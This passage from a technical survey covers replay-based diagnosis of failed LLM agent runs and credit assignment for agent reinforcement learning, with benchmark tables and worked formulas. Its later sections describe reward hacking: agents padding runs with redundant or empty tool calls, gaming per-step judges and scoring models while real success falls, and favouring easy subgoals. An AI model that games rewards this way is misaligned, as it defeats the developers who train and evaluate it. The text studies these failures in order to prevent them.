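Zhang's survey states the conditions formally. Let *z* be the state before an action, *a* the action the agent took, and *a*′ an alternative chosen by some rule *q*. Let *R*(*a*) be the final score when the run continues from *a*, and let ρ stand for everything about the continuation: the agents, the step limit, the scoring and the source of randomness. The effect of the action is

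Δ = E[*R*(*a*) − *R*(*a*′) | same *z*, *a*′ ∼ *q*, ρ].

The average difference between paired continuations is an unbiased estimate of Δ if both branches start from the same restored state, both actions are possible there, and both branches follow the same ρ. The restored states must also be a fair sample of the situations the claim is about. The estimate is then unbiased because each continuation is a fair draw from what would follow its action. Using the same random numbers in both branches may make the estimate more precise, but does not change what it estimates.

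The result of a re-run depends on what replaces the step's original output. Replacing the retriever's $644m with the right figure shows how much a correct retrieval would have helped, while using a fresh attempt by the same retriever shows how much luck mattered.

A text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's example, an agent acts exactly when a hidden condition holds. Suppose the condition is a pop-up that appears on a web page in half of all runs, and the agent clicks a certain spot exactly when it appears. The log records the click but not the pop-up, and every run succeeds. Two different web pages could produce this log. On page A, the pop-up blocks the order until the agent clicks, and clicking without a pop-up does nothing. On page B, the pop-up disappears by itself, and clicking without one hits a button that cancels the order. The table gives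 the score for each combination of page, pop-up and click, where 1 means success.

| | Pop-up, click | Pop-up, no click | No pop-up, click | No pop-up, no click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Page B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average effect of clicking is

page A: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = +½

page B: ½(1 − 1) + ½(0 − 1) = −½.

The log contains only the first and last columns, which are identical, so an analyst who compares runs with and without a click is also comparing runs with and without a pop-up. Knowing about the pop-ups would not be enough to separate the two, because the agent always acts the same way in the same situation. Restoring the page with the pop-up and trying both actions shows what the click does. Giving the text log back to the model does not show this, because the log omits the pop-up.

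### ReplayRCA: scoring a diagnosis by its result

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turns the paired comparison into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents use 15 tools to compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. At the hardest level, some information is in QR codes and handwriting. A program compares the final state with the required one, down to the cent. The environment is deterministic, so the benchmark restores it to a given step by re-executing the recorded actions and confirming that every observation matches the original byte for byte.

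The diagnosing model reads the failed run and names a step *t* and one replacement action *a*′. It cannot send the agent any advice. Its score, called causal repair, is

ρ̂(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the original action and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each branch has *k* = 5 continuations.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts. They also restarted each run at its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and discarded it if more than 20% of the continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, 41 of them by the small model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Thirteen models diagnosed them:

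| Diagnosing model | Causal repair in points | 95% interval | Success after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | 40 to 63 | 55.8% |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | 38 to 59 | 53.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | 37 to 60 | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | 35 to 59 | 53.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | 35 to 55 | 50.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | +45.2 | 36 to 55 | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | 33 to 53 | 45.5% |
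| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | 32 to 54 | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +42.3 | 31 to 53 | 53.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +38.4 | 28 to 48 | 46.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | 26 to 47 | 48.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | 26 to 47 | 47.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | 22 to 43 | 34.5% |

The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 differences between pairs was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4 at the highest setting. The more solid result is that one well-chosen action rescued about half of these runs. Five runs failed with every model, and some of them may have needed more than one correction.

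Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success in 27.7% of continuations. Its causal repair was −0.6, close to the zero expected when the action is unchanged. Without the placebo, a benchmark would have credited those successes to the random choice of step. Many of these steps probably came before the first irreversible action, when the agent could still redo its research.

Naming the last step scored well on omissions but did badly here. When Canale and Soulis required GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Agreeing with other models did not guarantee a good repair either. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of the runs, but six models had higher repair scores.

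### Two diagnoses one step apart

In one 44-step run, an agent paid a customer the right compensation but sent an incomplete email about it. The models' corrections had very different effects:

| Correction | Models | Success with the correction | Success with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | Seven | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a better email | Two | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
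| Step 34: look up a certain order | Two | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | One | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | One | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last correction, by Gemini 3.8 Flash, replaced a correct refund with a wrong one, which no later email could fix. Leaving the refund alone gave the agent another chance to write the email, which it got right three times out of five. A benchmark that accepts answers within one step of the label might have counted this diagnosis as nearly right.

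With five continuations in each branch, these scores are rough. If the true success rates were 80% and 20%, the standard error of the difference would be

√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/5) = 0.25,

or 25 points. Such errors largely average out over 62 runs, but an engineer studying a single failure would need more continuations. Twenty in each branch would halve the standard error.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

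Canale and Soulis also asked models to supervise runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, with only one replacement allowed per run. It did not know whether the run would fail, and the 62 failures had 25 successful runs mixed in. Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failures:

| Model | Causal repair afterwards | Causal repair during the run |
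|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002). Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read a document or an order rather than redo the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. An agent that reads something early still has to make the important decision itself and can repeat its mistake. In 40% of the runs, Sol intervened before the step it later identified as decisive.

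DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with freely available weights, prevented significantly more failures than Sol. It also generated about eight times as many tokens at each check, so a small supervisor may not be faster. These results come from one simulated retailer, and only one of the four models showed a clear gap.

### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

Someone who doesn't know the right action can let the agent choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this as its basic test. The system resamples the action at a step from the same model, continues the run many times, and measures how often it still fails. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch models from that step on.

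Redrawing one step also redraws every later one, which can make a step that worked look like the cause of the failure. Suppose Cedar's retriever returns the fiscal-year figure in 60% of runs and everything else always works. Redrawing Alder's retrieval at step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%, because Cedar's retrieval at step 4 also runs again. Redrawing step 3 or step 4 has the same effect, while redrawing step 5 has none. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is step 4 here. A system with a dependency graph could avoid part of the problem by re-running only the steps that depend on the redrawn one.

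The rule selects the last step where redrawing can save the run, which may come after the original mistake. If the growth agent sometimes notices mismatched dates, redrawing step 7 will also save some runs. With enough continuations to detect this, the rule would select step 7.

Steps can also interact. Suppose a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time. In a failed run, redrawing one step while the other stays wrong lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.40, although redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Shah therefore averages each step's effect over the case where the other step stays wrong and the case where it is redrawn too:

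½(1 − 0.30) + ½(0.30 − 0.09) = 0.455.

The two shares now add up to 0.91. This average is a simple case of the Shapley value from game theory. In a synthetic test with the same total, the system estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third one. Shah validated the method only on synthetic examples, so its accuracy on real agent failures is unknown.

### Testing an explanation: DoVer and REFLECT

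*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's reading of the trace. It splits the run wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, proposes an explanation of the failure for each part, and rewrites the plan or an instruction to a sub-agent. It then resumes from a saved state three times. An explanation counts as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two but make little or no progress. Most other results are inconclusive.

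Continuations succeeded 17.6% of the time on the fixed team's runs from Who&When, 27.5% on easier research questions, and 49.0% on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems. Between 29% and 67% of the explanations for the research runs were inconclusive, often because a sub-agent could not carry out the new instruction. One web agent, for example, had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, DoVer could solve three runs that it had left unresolved.

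Ma and colleagues did not report reruns without an edit, so it is unclear how many of these runs would have recovered anyway. *MASIF* (2026) suggests that most of the mathematics runs could have. On the same problem set and type of system, restarting without any change rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and repairs gave no clear additional benefit. At that rate, an edit with no effect would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three test about 38% of the time. However, the two studies may have used different models, and in four of MASIF's seven setups repairs rescued many more runs than a plain restart. The rate of recovery without repair also varies widely, and Canale and Soulis cite another study in which unguided reruns fixed only 6.9% of failures.

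DoVer can also reject a correct explanation. In the version of the Cedar run where the currency tool applies an old rate, correcting the reporting period still leaves Cedar last, so DoVer might reject the period as an explanation even though the run did use the wrong period.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to improve the diagnosis itself. It names a step, tests a specific patch by replaying the run, and uses any change from failure to success as evidence when it diagnoses the failure again. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model, with the largest gains on traces of structured tool use. Its controls include placebos and patches at the wrong step. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repaired runs used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2. Temperature sets how random a model's choices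 are, so the two branches did not meet the condition of sharing a source of randomness.

### A proposed reporting standard

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Researchers should either actually continue the run from a restored state in which only that part of the history differs, or use a method that has been tested on a representative set of such interventions. They should also report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which unedited restored runs agree with a separately executed original. If exact agreement is impossible, they can instead show that restored and original runs give sufficiently similar results on average.

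Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay all lack such a measurement. They do not discuss ReplayRCA, which appeared a month earlier. ReplayRCA's byte-for-byte check provides much of the evidence they want, but the check covers the run only up to the restored step, and it was done in a simulated environment where such checks are easy.

The standard also distinguishes an agent's history from the state of the world. Suppose the Cedar retriever had copied $644m into a shared spreadsheet. If the engineer corrected its message but not the spreadsheet, the re-run would start from a state that could never have occurred, with the right figure in the message and the wrong one in the spreadsheet. To measure the mistake's full effect, the engineer has to correct both or restore the run to a point before the retriever wrote anything.

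It's not yet clear how much the certificate would matter in practice. In the experiment with random tool failures, the final grade never changed, even when the restored runs took a different course. But that experiment used a fixed program that knew the right actions and retried after failures, and a language model might react differently.

### Cost and outside effects

Testing every step is expensive because each test repeats the rest of the run. For a run of *T* steps and *k* continuations per branch, it takes about

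2*k* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *kT*(*T* + 1)

agent steps, if continuations are as long as the remainder of the original run. With 66 steps and five continuations, that is 22,110. Testing three suspects near the middle takes about 990, which is why it makes sense to read the trace first. The whole ReplayRCA study, including its development, used 66,074 model calls and about 960 million tokens. Adding the ability to save and restore states is another expense. Ma and colleagues had to build it into both of the systems they tested.

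Replaying a payment step with real services would make the payment again, and a refund would not restore the earlier state because the customer would have seen both transactions. The replay therefore needs copies of the databases and stand-ins for the outside services, such as an email stand-in that stores messages without sending them. Shah's demonstrations use such substitutes, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects.

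Websites cause a different problem, because a saved page only helps if the agent repeats its original request, and corrections are often meant to change what it requests. If the Cedar retriever now looks for half-year reports, the original run has no saved copy of them. The engineer can let the retriever search the live web, but pages may have changed since the original run. Running both branches at about the same time keeps the comparison fair, because any change affects both. The result then describes how the correction works today, which may differ from how it would have worked in the original run.

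### The step that repairs and the step that caused

Even a perfect replay shows only that a correction works. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 could make the run succeed, and so could entering the right amount at step 40. Their benchmark accepts either correction, since an operator mainly wants the run to succeed.

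For similar reasons, human labels of the failed step can be uncertain. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 runs from Who&When and found the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. GPT-5 picked the labeled step in 53% of the clear runs and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors may have been reasonable alternatives to the human label.

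Some failures can't be traced to a particular step because the agent was never likely to succeed. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure partway through a run with the chance of failure from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small models, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely. Seven gave unstable results, and in the other five the agent was already likely to fail at the start. In those five cases, a stronger model or an easier subtask would probably help more than correcting any one step.

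A correction at step 1, 4, 7 or 8 could fix the Cedar run, even if that step was sound. If the orchestrator did not specify the calendar year, returning $690m at step 4 would still fix this run, but the next comparison would start with the same vague instruction.

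## Training on the outcome: credit for individual steps

Correcting an action fixes only the run in which it occurred. To make the same mistake less common, developers can train the underlying model on the outcomes of many runs. They then have to convert each run's single score into a score for each action.

### One reward for the whole run

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or judge scores the result, and an update makes some actions more likely and others less likely. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the model's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Researchers call π the policy. An update moves the model's parameters in the direction

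Σₜ *A*ₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *A*ₜ is the advantage, meaning how much better the action's return is than the return expected in that situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the expected return with a second network, which takes extra memory and can make training unstable.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and run *i*, with reward *R*ᵢ, gets the advantage

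*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*).

Suppose the model attempts the revenue comparison four times and ranks the companies correctly only in the first run. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The successful run gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Every action in a run receives that run's number. If the second run failed only because it used $644m for Cedar, its correct figures for Alder and Birch and its correct division also get −0.58. A pointless search in the successful run gets +1.73.

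These errors tend to average out, because pointless searches turn up in failed runs too, but this takes a lot of data. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, measuring that difference with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 800 runs with the action and 800 without it. In a long run with many tool calls, most actions have small effects like this, which are hard to detect amid the random variation from all the other actions.

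Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that GRPO also compares every action with the average result from the start of the task, even when the run has since reached a much better or worse position. If all four runs fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the outcome.

A trace also contains text that the model did not write, such as search results. Training software masks this text, so it receives no gradient. Without the mask, the model would learn to imitate search results, when it needs to learn which searches to make. Tool outputs still affect training indirectly, because later actions depend on them. If the currency tool applies an old rate and the run fails, training penalizes only the model's own actions.

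### Comparing actions in the same state

Most of the remedies were tested on two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based world, with up to 50 steps each. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue et al., 2025) presents GiGPO, which looks for states that occur more than once in a group of runs. If several runs reach the same page of search results and click different things, comparing their later rewards shows which click worked better. Each action's discounted return is the reward times γ raised to the number of steps left before the reward. GiGPO subtracts the average return of all actions taken from the same state from this return, then adds the result to the run's GRPO advantage.

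This example is from the paper, with a discount of γ = 0.95 and step counts added here. In one run, the agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another, it goes to the next page and fails.

| Action on the results page | Return | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Click the right product | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Click the wrong product | 0.95³ = 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

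The ranking is correct, but the wrong click still gets nearly as much credit as the right one, because the run recovered from it.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, the version of GiGPO that does not divide by the standard deviation raised success from 77.6% to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. With a smaller model, the added computation took about half a second of a six-minute iteration. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred, partly because untrained agents loop through the same states. When no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

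A program also has to decide which states count as the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. A live web page may change between visits in ways that don't matter to the task. Conversely, two agents on the same page may have read different documents beforehand, so the same click may be sensible for one and not the other.

### Training a model to score steps

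A process reward model scores each step of a run. Two research groups have developed versions for agents, both called AgentPRM. In the version from *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), the agent makes 10,000 runs, and a program averages the final rewards of all the runs that took a given action in a given state. The process reward model learns to predict these averages, and the agent learns to choose actions with high scores. The cycle then repeats with runs from the improved agent. Over three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 64.9% to 88.1% on ALFWorld.

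The other version, from Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, predicts both "promise", the chance of eventual success after an action, and "progress", the change in that chance since the previous step. Its training loss is

*L* = *L*(promise) + β*L*(progress),

where each term measures squared prediction error and β sets the balance. To label the steps, the researchers use the scoring model's own predictions for later steps, corrected by the final reward, so they need no fresh runs from each step. The usual alternative, 16 continuations from every step, used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and gave worse results.

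That alternative was crude, however, because it labeled a step as good if any of the 16 continuations succeeded. An action that leaves only a 5% chance of success would be labeled good 56% of the time. Xi and colleagues also used their scores mainly to choose among actions while the agent was running. On WebShop, this brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 76.0%, compared with 57.0% using a model that scores only outcomes. Their experiment with training an agent was small, but training was more stable with AgentPRM than with the other scoring models.

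An agent can learn to exploit a scoring model. In one of Choudhury's training runs, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps while the process reward kept rising. Training several scoring models on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, because all their scores rose. Retraining the scoring model on runs from the current agent helps, but only checks of actual success revealed the need to retrain.

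### Judging steps with hindsight

HCAPO, the method from Tan and colleagues, asks whether an action was more typical of successful runs than of runs in general. Its hindsight ratio is

ρ = P(*a* | *s*, success) / P(*a* | *s*) = P(success | *s*, *a*) / P(success | *s*),

where the second equality follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose Cedar's retriever opens the half-year reports in 20% of all runs and in 40% of successful ones. Then ρ = 2, and success is twice as likely after it opens them.

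Counting these frequencies would take many runs from the same state. HCAPO instead adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the words of each action. It divides this probability by the average for all actions in the run, which stands in for P(*a* | *s*). An action with predictable wording may therefore score well whether or not it helped. The method multiplies the ratio by the reward, which is zero in a failed run, so it cannot show which action was the mistake. In successful runs, it ignores negative adjustments to avoid punishing useful steps.

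With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, about the same as GiGPO. Spreading credit over neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%. *GraphHCA* (2026), which presents a later hindsight method, points out that HCAPO requires an extra pass of the model over the runs.

### Continuing from before and after a step

In September 2026, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROVER, which brings the paired replays of the previous section into training. A judge model compares a successful run with failed attempts at the same task and proposes up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The system restores the states just before and just after those turns, and the current agent continues eight times from each. The estimated effect is

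Δ = success rate from after − success rate from before.

If Δ is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of the actions in those turns. The judge's opinion therefore decides only where to look, and actual outcomes set the size of the credit. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, including a benchmark of questions that need searches:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
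| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as PROVER | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| GiGPO | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| CriticSearch (a judge assigns the credit) | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| PROVER with randomly chosen turns | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

Extra runs alone did not help, and testing random turns did not help on average. GiGPO's result on WebShop suggests its earlier gains there may not carry over to newer models, although the setups also differed. The spread Jung and colleagues report comes from repeating the evaluation, so it may understate how much results vary between training runs.

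PROVER generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, and each training step took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA. PROVER's main requirement is an environment that the system can restore exactly.

Keeping only positive estimates biases the bonus upward. Suppose the chosen turns have no effect, and the agent succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after them. With eight continuations from each point, Δ is positive 40% of the time by chance, and the average bonus is about 0.10. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a successful run in a group with two successes out of eight has an advantage of 0.75. The bias is noticeable but small next to that advantage.

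### Reading credit from the trained model

A model that has already been through reinforcement learning contains information about which actions its training favored. Training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers prove that if π* is the best possible policy under this penalty, then

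*A*(*s*, *a*) = β log(π*(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*)).

They call this quantity the progress advantage. If training raises the probability of a calendar-year search from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of a fiscal-year search from 0.8 to 0.4, the two searches score +1.10β and −0.69β. The result holds even when tools respond unpredictably.

The method needs only the probabilities from both models, with no labels or new runs, but companies that sell access to their models often do not provide these probabilities. The score is approximate because real training stops short of the best possible policy. The reference model also has to be reasonably close to the trained model, so that general differences in style do not obscure the signal, but not so close that there is little signal left.

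Oh and colleagues used the score to choose among eight attempts, predict failures and find failed steps. It beat trained reward models at choosing among attempts and came close to matching a specialized method at locating errors in Who&When. They did not use it as a training reward. Using it that way would be risky because it would reinforce whatever earlier training had strengthened, including any habit of exploiting a faulty test.

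### Has credit assignment been solved?

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, argue that nobody needs to train a scoring model, because a general-purpose one can simply answer a question about each step. They use Jev 1.13, a commercial decision model. It reads the log of a run and gives the probability *p* that each step made progress toward the goal. The credit for the step is

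*c* = (*p* − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group of runs. Training adds *c*, times a chosen weight, to the existing advantage.

This provides a signal even when every run fails. At the start of training, all eight runs failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of the 16 WebShop tasks. The table shows how much the added credit improved three methods with Qwen2.5-1.5B. GraphGPO is related to GiGPO and links recurring states in a graph.

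| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per ALFWorld run. Training with GRPO took less time with the scoring than without it because the agents learned to finish sooner.

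These are large gains for few extra resources, but the title claims more than the experiments support. They cover one small model and two benchmarks with short tasks. Most of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training. On the goals that did not, GRPO improved from 69.2% to 77.0%, in a single run of each version. The credit also made GiGPO worse at ALFWorld tasks with two objects, where success in familiar rooms fell from 81.1% to 67.8%.

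The method also relies on human knowledge of the task. In the ALFWorld question, the researchers tell the decision model that searching a new place counts as progress and that returning to an old one without a reason does not. For WebShop, they chose among four wordings of the question.

They also had to change the formula for WebShop. Untrained agents usually buy the wrong product, so purchases averaged a score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. Training with the original formula therefore discouraged buying, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three iterations of a pilot run. The researchers fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind.

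The decision model's answers are still only estimates of progress. Zhang's survey of credit assignment treats all such scores as proxies until someone calibrates them against continued runs or interventions. Fan and colleagues showed that their scores help training, but not that the scores match each step's effect on success.

### Rewarding verified subtasks

An acceptance test can supply a reward before the run ends. Cedar's retriever, for example, could earn this reward when its figure passes the source and period tests, whatever happens later. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming and command-line work. The agent first writes a plan in stages, and a model translates each stage's goal into a condition. Code checks the conditions it can, and a model judges the rest.

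Let α be +1 if the run succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let β be +1 if a stage meets its condition and −1 if not. The reward for that stage's actions is α + 0.5β in a successful run and α + 0.2β in a failed one:

| | Stage verified | Stage not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Run fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A verified stage in a failed run therefore never scores higher than an unverified stage in a successful one. The system compares each action only with actions in the same stage of other runs. It uses the stage rewards only when none of the runs in a group succeed or at least 75% do, because the outcome alone provides the least information in those cases.

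The resulting 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Across three benchmarks, the trained models beat their base models by an average of 9.89%, but this gain includes the effect of ordinary training on outcomes.

### How agents exploit step rewards

An agent rewarded for each step can learn to collect step rewards without finishing the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires repeated attempts at a fix, where an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times. They therefore penalize repeated and empty commands, and never reward individual tool calls, so that making more calls does not itself increase the reward.

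Redundant calls can ruin training entirely. *ASTRA* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded only the share of subtasks solved. The agent made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. Rewarding only the number of subtasks solved per call had the opposite effect, and the agent used tools too little. The remedy was to combine both in an F1 score. If an agent solves *m* of *n* subtasks with *c* calls, this simplifies to

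F1 = 2*m*/(*n* + *c*).

The balance is better, but it can still score giving up higher than finishing. Solving all four subtasks with 12 calls scores 0.50, while solving two with two calls and then giving up scores 0.67.

Agents also pad runs with steps that look productive. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that credited any valid step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but achieved nothing. After 60 iterations, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model.

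Easy subgoals cause a similar problem. WebShop agents, for example, learned to search more and buy less. The risk is greater if the agent can choose its own subgoals, because it could split the work into trivial pieces. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by training the planning step only on the final outcome.

Some researchers avoid step rewards. *BIRD-RL* (2026) found that extra rewards led agents to game the scoring when they debugged database queries, so its last training stage rewards only whether the final query works. But outcome rewards do not guarantee useful tool calls. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an audit of agents that work with images, which found that many of their tool calls had little causal influence on the answer.

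### Making step rewards depend on success

Rewarding a subtask only if the run later succeeds would stop an agent from collecting rewards in failed runs, but not from padding successful ones. If each verified subtask is worth 0.1 and success is worth 1, a successful run with five subtasks earns 1.5, and adding ten redundant lookups raises that to 2.5. To prevent this, the system would also have to reward each required subtask only once or cap the total reward.

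The rule also discards information from failed runs, where it is most needed. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, it would add no credit for the correct retrievals in the three failures. If all four runs failed, it would add no credit at all. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) does the opposite and gives partial credit only in failed runs, to rank them by how close they came to succeeding. Successful runs already meet every criterion, so extra credit there would count the same thing twice. Lean4AgenticRL gives credit in both successful and failed runs, but more in successful ones. These systems differ in too many other ways to show which rule is best.

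Later success does not prove that a subtask was done correctly, either. When Cedar's two fiscal-year errors cancel, the retriever would get a bonus for using the wrong method if a weak test accepted fiscal-year figures.

A better version of the reply rewards each step for how much it changes the chance of success. If Φ(*s*) is that chance in state *s*, a step from *s* to *s*′ receives a reward of Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). A redundant search receives no reward because it leaves the chance unchanged. An agent that raises its chance from 0.3 to 0.6, undoes its work and then repeats it receives +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, the same total as an agent that does the work once. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that rewards of this form, which they called potential-based shaping, do not change which policy is best.

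Φ is hard to measure. PROVER estimates it by continuing the run, which leaves the agent little to exploit except the final test. A process reward model predicts it, and Choudhury's agent learned to exploit the prediction. *TACO* (2026) instead compares the answers the agent would give before and after a tool call, which takes less compute. This works when a single call is decisive, but it can miss calls that matter only in combination. In the revenue comparison, retrieving Alder's figure may not improve the answer until the agent also has the figures for Birch and Cedar.

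### Choosing a method

Plain GRPO is a sensible starting point, particularly when runs are short and a fair share of them succeed. If it learns too slowly, the choice depends mostly on the environment:

| Situation | Method to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The same states recur and a program can recognize them | GiGPO | States that look alike but differ in what the agent has read |
| The system can restore the environment | PROVER | Incomplete restoration, and the cost of long continuations |
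| A program can check individual steps | Capped rewards for required subtasks | Padding, easy subgoals and weak tests |
| None of these | A decision model, a process reward model or HCAPO | Rising step scores without rising success |

Cedar's retriever would seldom return to the same state, because each run opens different documents. But developers could save the filings and restore a run from any point, and a program can check the dates of each figure. They could therefore reward each required figure once, when it passes the source and period tests, and use PROVER on a sample of runs to check whether those rewards track actual success. With any method, they should regularly measure success on tasks kept out of training, and stop training or retrain the scorer if success falls. An orchestrator that leaves out the word "calendar" would not learn from these rewards unless it also received some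 of the credit.

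## Training on the outcome: credit for sub-agents and the orchestrator

The simplest way to train agents that produce an outcome together is to give each one the team's score. Suppose the revenue comparison includes a checker that replies "looks fine" without opening a filing. Whenever the ranking is right, the checker gets the same score as the retrievers that did the work. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, point out that shared rewards can encourage such free-riding.

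A shared reward also penalizes agents for each other's mistakes. If the orchestrator leaves out the word "calendar" and the Cedar run fails, training penalizes the retriever for a reasonable reply to a vague question.

As with single steps, some of this evens out over many runs. But every other agent's luck also affects the score, so larger teams need more runs before the effect of one agent's effort can be detected. If the team nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails without the checker, training gives the checker almost no incentive to do its job.

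### Difference rewards and Shapley values

The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, compares the team's result with the result it would have had without one agent:

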